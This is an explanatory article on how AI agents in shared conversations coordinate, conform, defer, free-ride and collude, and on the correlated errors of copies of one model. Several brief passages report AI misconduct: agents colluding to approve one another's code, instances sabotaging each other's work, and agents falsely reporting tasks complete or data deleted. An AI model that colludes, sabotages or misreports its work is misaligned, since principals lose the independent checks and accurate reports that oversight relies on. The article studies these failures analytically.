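# How AI agents in one shared conversation coordinate, conform, defer, free-ride and collude

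## How several agents share one conversation

In a multi-agent conversation, several AI agents read one another's messages and reply in the same thread, forum or message board. Companies and research groups set up these conversations so that agents can divide a large job, pool information or catch one another's mistakes. Programmers use them to write and review code. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes in *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) how people and agents there work together in threads on Slack, an office chat program.

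Groups of agents can fail in some of the same ways as human committees. Members conform to the majority, defer to whoever seems to know best, leave the work to others, or collude at the expense of the people they work for. Social psychologists and economists have studied these habits in people for decades, and much of the vocabulary for agents comes from them. The comparison has limits because many agents in a group may run on the same trained model, agents don't tire, and software can copy a conversation from one agent to another word for word.

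### Agents, instances and contexts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model run in a loop with instructions, tools and a record of what has happened so far. On each pass, the model produces text, and the surrounding software carries out any action requested in the text, such as opening a file or sending a message, adds the result to the record, and runs the model again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, define an agent in much the same way, as a language model plus "software scaffolding" such as tools, memory and communication protocols. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

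An instance is one running copy of a model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can spread the high cost of training a leading model over millions of instances, because copying the model costs very little. Two instances of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, but they may have read different text.

An agent's context is all the text it has when it produces its next output, including its instructions, the messages so far, and the contents of any file it has opened. A spoken remark that nobody typed up has no effect on the agent. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), only the context, the scaffolding and the underlying model distinguish one agent from another. When all three are alike, agents act alike. One result is correlated error, in which several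 agents tend to get the same questions wrong in the same way.

A shared channel is a thread, forum or board whose messages every participating agent can read. Agents can share a channel without sharing the rest of their context. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents on two servers of the chat service Discord. On every turn, the software placed files describing the agent's persona, operating instructions and user in that agent's context. The agents could edit these files. Two agents therefore read the same Discord message in different contexts, and these contexts diverged further as the days went on.

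### One turn, step by step

In most toolkits, a manager program chooses which agent speaks next. AG2's *GroupChat*, a manual page for a toolkit that connects agents, lists four methods: a fixed order, a random draw, a human's choice, or a language model's choice, which is the default. The designer can also restrict who may follow whom. The order matters because it determines how much of the others' opinions a speaker can see. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds and reshuffled the order each round. The last agent to speak in a round had nine new messages in its context, while the first had none.

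The software then assembles the speaker's context. The input format of chat models has three roles: system for instructions, user for the person asking, and assistant for the model's own earlier words. None of these is meant for a colleague, so designers usually put colleagues' messages under the user role and add names. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave a Llama model its own statements as assistant turns and put all its peers' statements, together with the moderator's request, into a single user turn. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a structured header with the sender's name and the type of message, such as a proposal, question or failure report.

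In this format, another agent's opinion appears where the principal's orders normally go. Some products guard against agents mistaking one for the other. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the programming tool Claude Code shows the receiving agent a notice that the message came from another Claude session and not from the user, and no agent can give consent on the user's behalf.

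Small differences in the assembled text can strongly affect a model's answer. Ni and Zou had three scripted peers assert a wrong answer to questions that the model under test had just answered correctly. The small model Qwen3.5-4B switched to the peers' answer on 8% of questions when its own earlier answer stood in the context. When the researchers replaced that answer with a note that the model had submitted an answer, and kept the peers' messages the same, it switched on 89%.

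Only part of a model's output reaches the channel. Many models write out some reasoning before they answer, and an agent may also open files, run tests and keep notes. The software ordinarily posts only the closing message, so other participants who read "Agreed" cannot tell whether it followed an hour of testing or none. An agent can also take a turn without posting anything. By default, the software that Shapira and colleagues used woke each agent every thirty minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent returned a fixed phrase, which the software suppressed.

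Last, the manager distributes the message and decides whether to continue. According to Microsoft's guide to group chats in its Agent Framework, each agent keeps a separate session, and the orchestrator, the program in charge of the conversation, updates these sessions by broadcasting each new message to all the other agents. The guide includes a sample rule that ends the chat when the latest message comes from the designated reviewer and contains the word "approve". This rule would also end the chat if the reviewer wrote "I cannot approve this", because that message contains the word too.

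### Chats, forums and side channels

The procedure above is for a turn-based chat, in which a manager assigns turns and every agent receives every message. Some designs have no manager. In *Time to Talk* (2025), a study of agents that play the party game Mafia, each agent has a scheduler, which decides when to post, and a generator, which writes the message. The scheduler's prompt encourages the agent to speak if it has written less than its proportional share of the messages, and to listen if it has written more.

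A forum is looser still, because agents post and read when they choose. An agent may never open the message that contains the decisive objection. A lack of dissent is also weaker evidence of agreement in a forum than in a chat, because some of the silent agents haven't read the claim in question. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum of this kind while they searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Public forums can be much larger. Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, according to a count that Shapira and colleagues cite, and about 1,200 agents wrote on one message board in July 2026.

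A private channel is one that only some of the agents, or no human, can read. It often runs alongside a shared one. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents arrange meetings, compares three settings: direct messages only, a group chat for the participants in a given meeting, and a group chat for everyone. In *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), coding agents worked on shared files but could also message one another directly. Claude Code's teams use only private messages. Each agent has its own mailbox and must write to each recipient separately to reach everyone, although the user can open any agent's full transcript. An overseer who reads only the shared thread of a group with private channels can't tell how much of the conversation they have missed.

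### The cost of reading

Agents in a shared thread read more than they write. If a thread has 20 messages of 300 tokens each, and every agent rereads the whole thread before writing, the author of the first message reads nothing, the author of the second reads one message, and the author of the twentieth reads nineteen. Together they read 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19 = 190 messages, or 57,000 tokens, to write 6,000. In general, a thread of *n* messages of *m* tokens each requires *m* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of reading, which grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. Forty 300-token messages require 234,000 tokens of reading for 12,000 of writing.

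These figures exclude instructions, files and any reuse of stored computation. Providers can keep the results of processing a text and reuse them when the next request starts with the same text. If four agents take turns in a fixed order and each one's stored results last until its next turn, each agent has to process only the messages that have arrived since it last spoke, three at most. The newly processed text then falls from 57,000 tokens to 16,200. The saving is lost if the stored results expire before the agent's next turn. For an agent in a Claude Code team, they last five minutes by default, and a slow teammate can easily take that long.

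The other way to save is to show each agent less of the conversation. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents saw only the current round and the previous five, so an objection raised in the first round and never repeated was missing from every agent's context by the seventh. A limit on length can therefore make a group lose track of an argument that nobody has answered.

### Four reviewers and one transcript

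Suppose a company asks four agents, A, B, C and D, to review a change to the code that resets customers' passwords. A posts "looks safe". B, C and D each post "Agreed". The company's software counts four approvals and deploys the change.

It may be that all four examined the code and would have said the same alone. But at least five other histories end in the same four lines:

- **Persuasion** is a change of answer because of evidence or argument. B had suspected a flaw, took A's verdict as a reason to look again, and found that the suspicion was wrong.
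- **Conformity** is moving to the answer or conduct of the majority because it is the majority's. D would have objected, but three approvals already stood in the thread.
- **Deference** is yielding to a particular agent because of its supposed knowledge, role or authority. A's name in the thread was "security lead".
- **Free-riding** is taking the benefit of a joint effort while contributing less than one's share. C never opened the file.
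- **Collusion** is coordination among agents that benefits them or their goals at the expense of a principal, a rival or the public. The four had arranged in a private channel to pass one another's code.

Telling these behaviors apart requires four facts that the thread does not contain: each agent's private answer (what it answers when asked alone, before it sees the others' messages); why any agent yielded; what checking the agents did; and whose interest the agreement served.

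| | Private answer | Reason for writing "Agreed" | Checking done | Interest served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | "unsafe" or unsure | evidence or argument | at least the disputed point | the principal's |
| Conformity | "unsafe" or unsure | how many had agreed | any amount | no one's in particular |
| Deference | "unsafe" or unsure | who had spoken | any amount | the principal's, if the trust is deserved |
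| Free-riding | often a guess | others seem to have done the work | little or none | the agent's own economy |
| Collusion | possibly "unsafe" throughout | an understanding among the agents | any amount | the agents', against the principal |

Of the four, the private answer is the easiest to obtain. The experimenter asks each agent the question in a separate call and never posts the reply. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) did this with groups of four agents in 480 scenarios, where the options were to proceed, to block or to refer the case for further review. After giving their private decisions, the agents saw comments that hinted at a wrong option without stating any vote. Qwen-2.5-7B was right 77.0% of the time in private and 29.2% in public. In 47.3% of its scenarios, at least three of the four agents were right in private but at most one was still right in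 public. That share was 9.8% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the lowest of the nine models. The comments were scripted, so these results show how easily agents give way to them, but not how often other agents would write them unscripted.

Asking agents again in private after the discussion helps distinguish those that changed their answer from those that only went along with the group, but it does not show that a good argument caused the change. Huang and colleagues planted three agents in a group of ten to promote a false answer. In the turns that followed a message promoting it, the other agents gave the false answer in private 51.6% of the time but endorsed it in the chat only 19.7% of the time, which suggests that an agent can adopt an error without saying so to the group.

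To find out why D yielded, an experimenter has to vary the thread and see whether D's answer changes. If the answer changes when A's message stays the same but the number of agents who agree with it is different, that points to conformity. A change after A is given a different title points to deference, and a change after a test result is added or removed points to persuasion. Asking D why it agreed isn't enough, because its explanation may not describe the actual reason.

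How much an agent checked can be judged from the logs, which show whether it opened the changed file and whether it ran anything. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, since Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted them. Interest is the hardest of the four to establish, and requires examining the agents' instructions and incentives, as well as any messages they exchanged outside the conversation. A case can also fall under more than one heading, since D may have both followed the majority and skipped the file.

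A company can also arrange the review so that the question rarely arises. In its instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic suggests giving reviewers separate concerns (security, performance, test coverage) and having them report to a lead agent that combines the findings. It warns that when agents investigate in sequence, the first theory biases whatever follows, but it gives no measurements. The arrangement still has an obvious advantage, because reviewers who report before reading one another's findings are already giving their private answers.

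### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues instead classify the failures of groups of agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' objectives coincide. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to cooperate. Conflict, which they define broadly, occurs when agents whose objectives differ but overlap reach one outcome although another would be better for at least one agent and worse for none. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want, such as between competing sellers.

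Their example of miscoordination concerns two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained on American and one on Indian rules for making way for an ambulance. Both tried to clear the road, but one moved right and the other left. They failed in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Anthropic saw conflict in one of its own experiments, where three instances were told to rewrite the same program in three different languages and began to sabotage one another's work.

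The case of the four reviewers could fall into any of these classes. If they all wanted a sound review and each assumed that another had run the tests, they miscoordinated. If each left the testing to the others to protect its own budget, the case is a conflict, even if their messages were polite. If they agreed to approve the code without checking it, they colluded, and the company lost the independence it was relying on. Hammond and colleagues note that many schemes for overseeing AI depend on agents *not* cooperating in this way.

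Conformity and deference do not fit this scheme well. An agent with the right objective can still adopt a wrong answer because three others gave it. Hammond and colleagues treat failures caused by incompetence or vulnerability separately, as risk factors, while Reid and colleagues list "conformity bias" as a failure mode in its own right. Whether a failure comes from incompetence or from competent pursuit of an objective affects what to expect from better models. Hammond and colleagues think miscoordination will tend to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They think conflict and collusion may grow worse, since a more capable agent is also better at pursuing an objective its principal would not want.

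## Shared training: why copies of one model act alike

Agents can fail together just because they run on the same model, even if they share no goal and exchange no messages. In August 2026, Anthropic described thirty agents that started work on a game at the same moment. Eighteen gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop where the agents had no guidance on subject, several agents, across more than one run, titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

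### Many draws from one set of probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two instances with the same weights and context compute the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences, so only the random draw can make their outputs differ. Their outputs differ more often when the probability is spread over more options. If 30 agents each choose a branch name and one name has a probability of 60%, about 18 will choose it, even though none has seen another's choice. If the most likely name has a probability of only 5%, one or two will choose it.

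Much of the concentration comes from post-training, the stage in which a developer uses example answers and ratings to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed the open model family Olmo 3 through this stage and drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks. By their measure, the 16 answers amounted to about 3.4 distinct ones before post-training and 1.8 after it. The content converged, though the wording stayed varied. In the version that reasons before it answers, most of the loss came when the developer trained it on text from two other models, and switching off the reasoning did not bring the variety back. Some variety was lost only because the model made fewer mistakes. On a test of following instructions, however, most of the narrowing remained when the researchers counted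 only correct answers.

Using a larger model may not make its copies act less alike. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that in the Qwen and Llama families, larger models gave more varied answers than smaller ones before post-training but less varied answers after it.

It is harder to say whether copies of a model are more alike than people are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar they were in meaning. The average similarity of one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this baseline is too low, because two answers to the same request score about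 0.7 even if they express different ideas. They still found strong concentration. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since Heraclitus, and there is no good human sample for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

Copies of one model still diverge, because each sampled token joins the context, and after one different token every later step starts from different text. Different names and roles make the contexts differ from the start. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their request, for instance by casting the model as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.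 Later speakers in a thread can also avoid earlier speakers' choices. The thirty game-builders had little chance to do this because they all started at once.

### When agents should match and when they should differ

Similarity helps agents that must make the same choice without communicating. Suppose two agents each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win only if the numbers match. Random picks match once in a hundred tries. People do better by choosing a number that stands out, such as 1, 50 or 100, which game theorists call a focal point. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave language models questions of this kind that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the best answer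 more often depended on cultural knowledge. Models from the same family coordinated better because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help. After long deliberation, GPT-oss-120B often picked the first option on a list, even though the researchers had shuffled the options.

The same likeness hurts when agents need to choose differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told pairs of instances that they ran the same model, then had them play one-round games without communicating. A score of 1 meant the best joint outcome, −1 the worst joint outcome, and 0 the worst symmetric equilibrium, a state in which neither player could gain by changing its choice alone. Most models scored above 0 in games that reward matching, but several small models scored below −0.5 in games that reward differing, because both instances kept making the same choice. The two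 commercial models in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did much better, but the researchers did not test them in games between two teams of two or three agents each, where the small models struggled.

Numbering the agents can keep copies of one model from all choosing the same job. If agent 1 takes the first job and agent 2 takes the second, identical reasoning leads to different choices. Without such a rule, agents tend to duplicate one another's work. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), agents that acted only on their shared view of a kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked all chose the same station, and none of them prepared the ingredient it needed.

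In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. Anthropic's agents played this game repeatedly and could talk to one another. They settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time, which ruined their rewards. Shared reasoning might equally well favour cooperation, since an agent whose opponent will decide exactly as it does runs no risk of cooperating alone. When Sinishaw and colleagues ran a one-round version, most models scored above the outcome of mutual betrayal. Similarity makes copies act alike, but it doesn't determine whether they cooperate or betray. Acting alike can also benefit the agents at other people's expense, as when copies that act for rival sellers match one another's prices.

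Simultaneous moves are especially harmful when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) explains that random choices would be safer, provided that each agent randomises independently. Suppose 100 agents share 50 places and each asks for one with a probability of one half. Demand averages 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so it seldom leaves the range from 40 to 60. If the agents' decisions instead have a correlation of 0.5 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), demand still averages 50, but its standard deviation rises to about 36, and the system swings between nearly empty and overloaded.

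### How many opinions nine agents amount to

Correlation also limits what a principal learns by asking several agents. Suppose *n* agents estimate a quantity. Each agent's error has variance σ² (a measure of its spread), and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of the summed errors contains *n* terms of σ², one for each agent, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of *r*σ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

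σ²/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The average of *k* independent agents would have variance σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine agents amount to 9/5, or 1.8, independent opinions when *r* = 0.5, and to 9/2.6, or about 3.5, when *r* = 0.2. Adding more agents soon makes almost no difference, because *k* can never exceed 1/*r*. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) sets out how the derivation also covers votes, with σ² equal to *p*(1 − *p*) for voters who are right with probability *p*.

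| Correlation of errors | 3 agents | 9 agents | 30 agents | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 30 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the four reviewers of the password change run on the same model and *r* is 0.8, their approvals are worth about 1.2 independent approvals, even if all four read the code carefully.

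Measured correlations between copies can be that high or higher. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough estimates of hard-to-know quantities from 15 open models, most of them small. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, which makes thirty copies equivalent to 1.10 independent opinions. Averaging thirty answers reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. The copies answered before any communication, so they had not influenced one another. On each question, their answers varied independently around the model's typical answer, which was itself inaccurate. Averaging removes that variation but not the error in the typical answer. Three rounds of discussion had much the same effect, cutting disagreement within teams by 93% without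 changing the shared error. Raising the temperature, which makes less likely tokens more frequent, changed the teams' error by about 1% at most.

Majority voting is appealing because of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters err independently, a larger group is right more often, and its accuracy approaches certainty as it grows. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time reach 90% by majority. Suppose instead that all nine give the same answer on half the questions, still right 70% of the time, and answer independently on the other half. The correlation of their errors, *r*, is then 0.5, and the majority is right 80% of the time. Adding more voters cannot raise this above 85%. If they give the same answer on only a fifth of the questions, *r* is 0.2, the nine reach 86%, and the limit is 94%.

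Other patterns of shared error give other ceilings. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, assume that each vote depends on the sum of a shared component and a private one, both drawn from a bell curve. In an infinitely large committee the private components cancel out, and the majority errs with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√ρ)

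where *p* is one agent's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the agents' underlying sums, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, an infinite committee still errs on about 14% of cases, against 20% for one agent.

### Mixing models from different developers

Putting different models in the group, the obvious remedy, helps less when they make the same mistakes, as they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if errors were random. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer, and also between accurate models from different developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose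 the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on that test and the best single model scored 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to the answers of nine models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine amounted to 2.18 independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for independent judges with the same individual error patterns. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the questions. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions. *Design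 and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a panel of three models from different developers, whose error correlations were between 0.53 and 0.69. The panel's majority scored 82.9%, compared with about 91% for independent voters.

Different models are still less alike than copies of one model. Three studies each measured both on the same task: Chen's *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Li and Hai's, and Fortuna and Bertalanič's. They used different measures of correlation, so the figures in this table can be compared only within a row.

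| Study | What the correlation compares | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | size of errors in estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Li and Hai | sums underlying yes-or-no votes | 1.00 (median) | about 0.6 |
| Chen | wrong answers to test questions | 0.80 | 0.42 |

For nine agents, Chen's two correlations correspond to 1.2 and 2.1 independent opinions, so mixing models adds about one independent opinion. Whether this makes the group more accurate depends on how good its members are. When the members were about equally good, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models of unequal quality, the majority answer did worse than the trio's best member by an average of 10 points on the harder questions, because two weak models can outvote a strong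 one. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similarly accurate models reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, helps explain why the gain is small. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability

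*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that each accept 20% of false claims, this would lower the rate of shared mistakes from 9.8% to 8.2%. Halving each model's error rate while leaving *r* at 0.36 would lower it to 4.2%. When the researchers read each model's verdict from its internal activity, they found that both models accepted 8.9% of the false claims in pairs from different families and 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the verdicts, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

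A vote can't recover an answer that no member gave. Chen found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, more than twice as many as expected from the correlations between pairs of models. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model was always right, but when the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten. These counts are small, but writing answers is closer to what agents mostly do in a shared thread.

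Researchers have not settled why models from rival developers make similar mistakes. The models learn from much of the same public text, and some, such as Olmo 3, also learn from other models' output. Some test questions would also mislead any reader, and some answer keys are wrong, although Fortuna and Bertalanič found that removing suspect questions changed little.

Voting is not the only reason to mix models. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family, because a situation that makes one instance misbehave is likely to make its copies misbehave too. A model acting as judge may also favour answers from its own family. In debates, agents that behave differently from one another are less likely to lock into a biased answer, according to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*.

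### Agents with different histories

In most of these experiments, every agent had the same prompt. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude. Its search for security flaws supports this expectation, since the 45 agents began with identical prompts but built their own tools and gradually specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Giving agents different prompts may also help. When Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each agent in a team its own instructions for approaching the estimate, the teams improved, but the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

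Different histories make two agents act differently only if those histories bear on the decision. If one agent has spent a week on tax returns and another on travel bookings, they may still give a new code branch the same name. Anthropic expects many agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. Shared surroundings can also make agents with different histories act alike. Anderson's example is a company's central code repository, where a single feature could trigger the same misconduct in every agent that works there. A shared channel has a similar effect by design, because it puts the same messages into every participant's context.

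## Exact copying of context and the absence of fatigue

Software can copy a conversation exactly, so an agent that missed it could read the original instead of relying on somebody's account, as a person who misses a meeting must. In practice the copy often leaves something out. Agents also seem to avoid the fatigue a person feels in a long meeting, because a model's weights do not change with use, but long-running agents have limits of their own.

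### Joining, forking and handing over

An agent can get information from another agent in three ways. It can read the shared thread. Software can fork the other agent, copying its whole context into a second instance of the same model. Or a departing agent can write notes for its successor, which matters when one coordinator hands over to another, as happened on the July 2026 message board.

| Method | What the new agent receives | What it lacks |
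|---|---|---|
| Reading the thread | every posted message, word for word | the others' unposted reasoning, files and test results |
| Fork | the first agent's whole context | only what the software had already deleted |
| Handover notes | what the predecessor wrote down | everything the predecessor left out |

An agent that joins a conversation late can catch up quickly by reading the transcript. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol can take in 1.05 million at once. People need hours to read a long transcript and remember only part of it, whereas an agent keeps the whole text in its context.

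Software can also fork an agent, and nothing like that happens to people. Flux, one of the agents that Shapira and colleagues ran, mistook its own Discord messages for those of a second Flux. It concluded that it might have been "forked from identical workspace state" and began posting its own source code to compare with the supposed copy's. The confusion lasted about six minutes.

An agent that reads the thread doesn't see reasoning that nobody posted. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested how losing earlier reasoning affected single agents reproducing published research. They deleted each agent's reasoning before the software summarised the agent's work so far. GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as before. The test covered only three research papers.

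### How people and models retell

Serial reproduction is a method for studying how a story changes as people pass it on. One person reads the story and writes it down from memory, the next does the same with that version, and so on. Frederic Bartlett made the method well known with his book *Remembering* (1932). His English participants shortened a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and made it more familiar. One of them turned the ghosts into a tribe called the Ghosts.

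Much of the loss in retelling comes from passing material between people rather than from recalling it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited* (2014), people recalled lists of words. The number of correct words held steady when one person recalled the list several times, but fell markedly when the list went from person to person. Related words that had never been on the list survived equally well either way, so errors made up a growing share of what people passed on. Still, Ost and Costall warn in *Misremembering Bartlett* against concluding that people always distort what they recall. Bartlett thought his experiments encouraged people to shorten what they recalled, and he noted that stories within one community often change very little.

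Models retell stories differently from people. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, had people and an early version of ChatGPT retell 116 short stories in chains of three. At each step, 55–60% of people's words and concepts were new. ChatGPT shortened the story sharply in the first retelling and changed it little after that. One story was about a lonely man whose neighbours used work as an excuse to get away from his talk about politics. By the third human retelling, he and his wife were fighting over politics. ChatGPT stayed closer to the original, but its versions presented the neighbours' excuse as the real reason.

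Longer chains of models lose much more. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, sent a 195-word news article through chains of 100 steps, where each instance of Gemini 3.0 Flash had to share the important parts with the next. Of 26 details, 8.8 survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived, but quotations and expressions of doubt had half-lives of one to three steps, so a warning that costs were likely to rise could become a statement that they would. In another experiment, ten texts about artificial sweeteners ranged from extreme caution to absolute certainty, and after 100 steps all expressed much the same moderate confidence. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, had earlier found that chains of models pull texts toward particular levels of length, difficulty and positivity.

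These chains lost detail because the instructions told agents to select what to pass on. If the software had forwarded the article itself, the hundredth agent would have read the same text as the first. Agents therefore lose their advantage over people whenever they report to one another in their own words, as subagents do when they send their findings to an orchestrator.

### Copying a specialist

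Human teams avoid some retelling when members remember who knows what and ask that person, instead of all learning everything. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed this idea, called a transactive memory system, in 1985. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) divides it into learning who has which expertise, staying aware of it, and getting information through the right colleague. According to *Hivemind* (2026), people stop keeping track of who knows what as their workload grows, which is the main reason such systems have not spread beyond small, stable teams.

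A team of agents can copy a specialist. If one agent has spent days learning how a company's payment code works, software can fork it into five, and each fork can take a different task. The forks can get more done than one agent could, but they add little as checks on each other's work because they tend to make the same mistakes.

Large teams of agents still need a directory for deciding which agent to ask. If 45 specialists have each filled half their context, no single agent can hold everything they know. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) proposes a memory system for agent teams that assigns roles using a profile of each agent's abilities and a record of how teams have worked together. This directory can go out of date, because two forks start to know different things as soon as they receive different tasks.

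### Mistakes that stay in the thread

Exact copying also preserves errors. Suppose agent A posts that a password-reset link expires after a day, and agent B corrects this to an hour. Both figures remain in the thread, and every agent rereads both before it writes, whereas people in a group may forget the wrong one.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It tested five small open models on looking up facts in long texts. A single statement giving a conflicting value for the fact multiplied the loss in performance by 9 to 110, and more such statements made it worse even when the text stayed the same length. The largest model had 3 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to the much stronger models most working agents use. It would still be sensible to edit the wrong message rather than just reply to it.

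Information that an agent deletes from its memory files can remain in its context. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher demanded that an agent named Ash erase the names of lab members. Ash removed them from its memory files and said the record was gone, but the names were still in the context of the current session, and another researcher soon caught the contradiction. In a shared channel, every agent that has read a message may have another copy of it in its context.

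A word-for-word record lets anyone look up who first made a claim and on what grounds. In the chains that Ghafouri and Ferrara ran, attributions were among the details that disappeared.

### Summaries that save space

When a context approaches its limit, the software usually prompts the model to summarise its work, discards the history, and continues from the summary. Programmers call this compaction, and like retelling, it loses details that exact copying would keep.

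Salle and colleagues measured what compaction removes. They told agents to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real users working with coding agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

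The agents' scores, however, hardly fell. Compacting the context at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Salle and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, in which the goal never changed and the agent could reread its progress in saved files. The rules existed only in the context. Similarly, agreements between agents, such as "nobody touches the login code until Friday", are often recorded only in the conversation.

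*KVMem* (2026) explains why no summary can be safe for every purpose. A summary discards information, so some different histories have the same summary. Suppose reviewer B ran the tests in one history and only skimmed the code in another, and both summaries read "B approved". An agent that has only the summary can't tell whether B ran the tests. To keep that detail, the summariser would have had to know that someone would ask about it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is also a new text in another voice, so it can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

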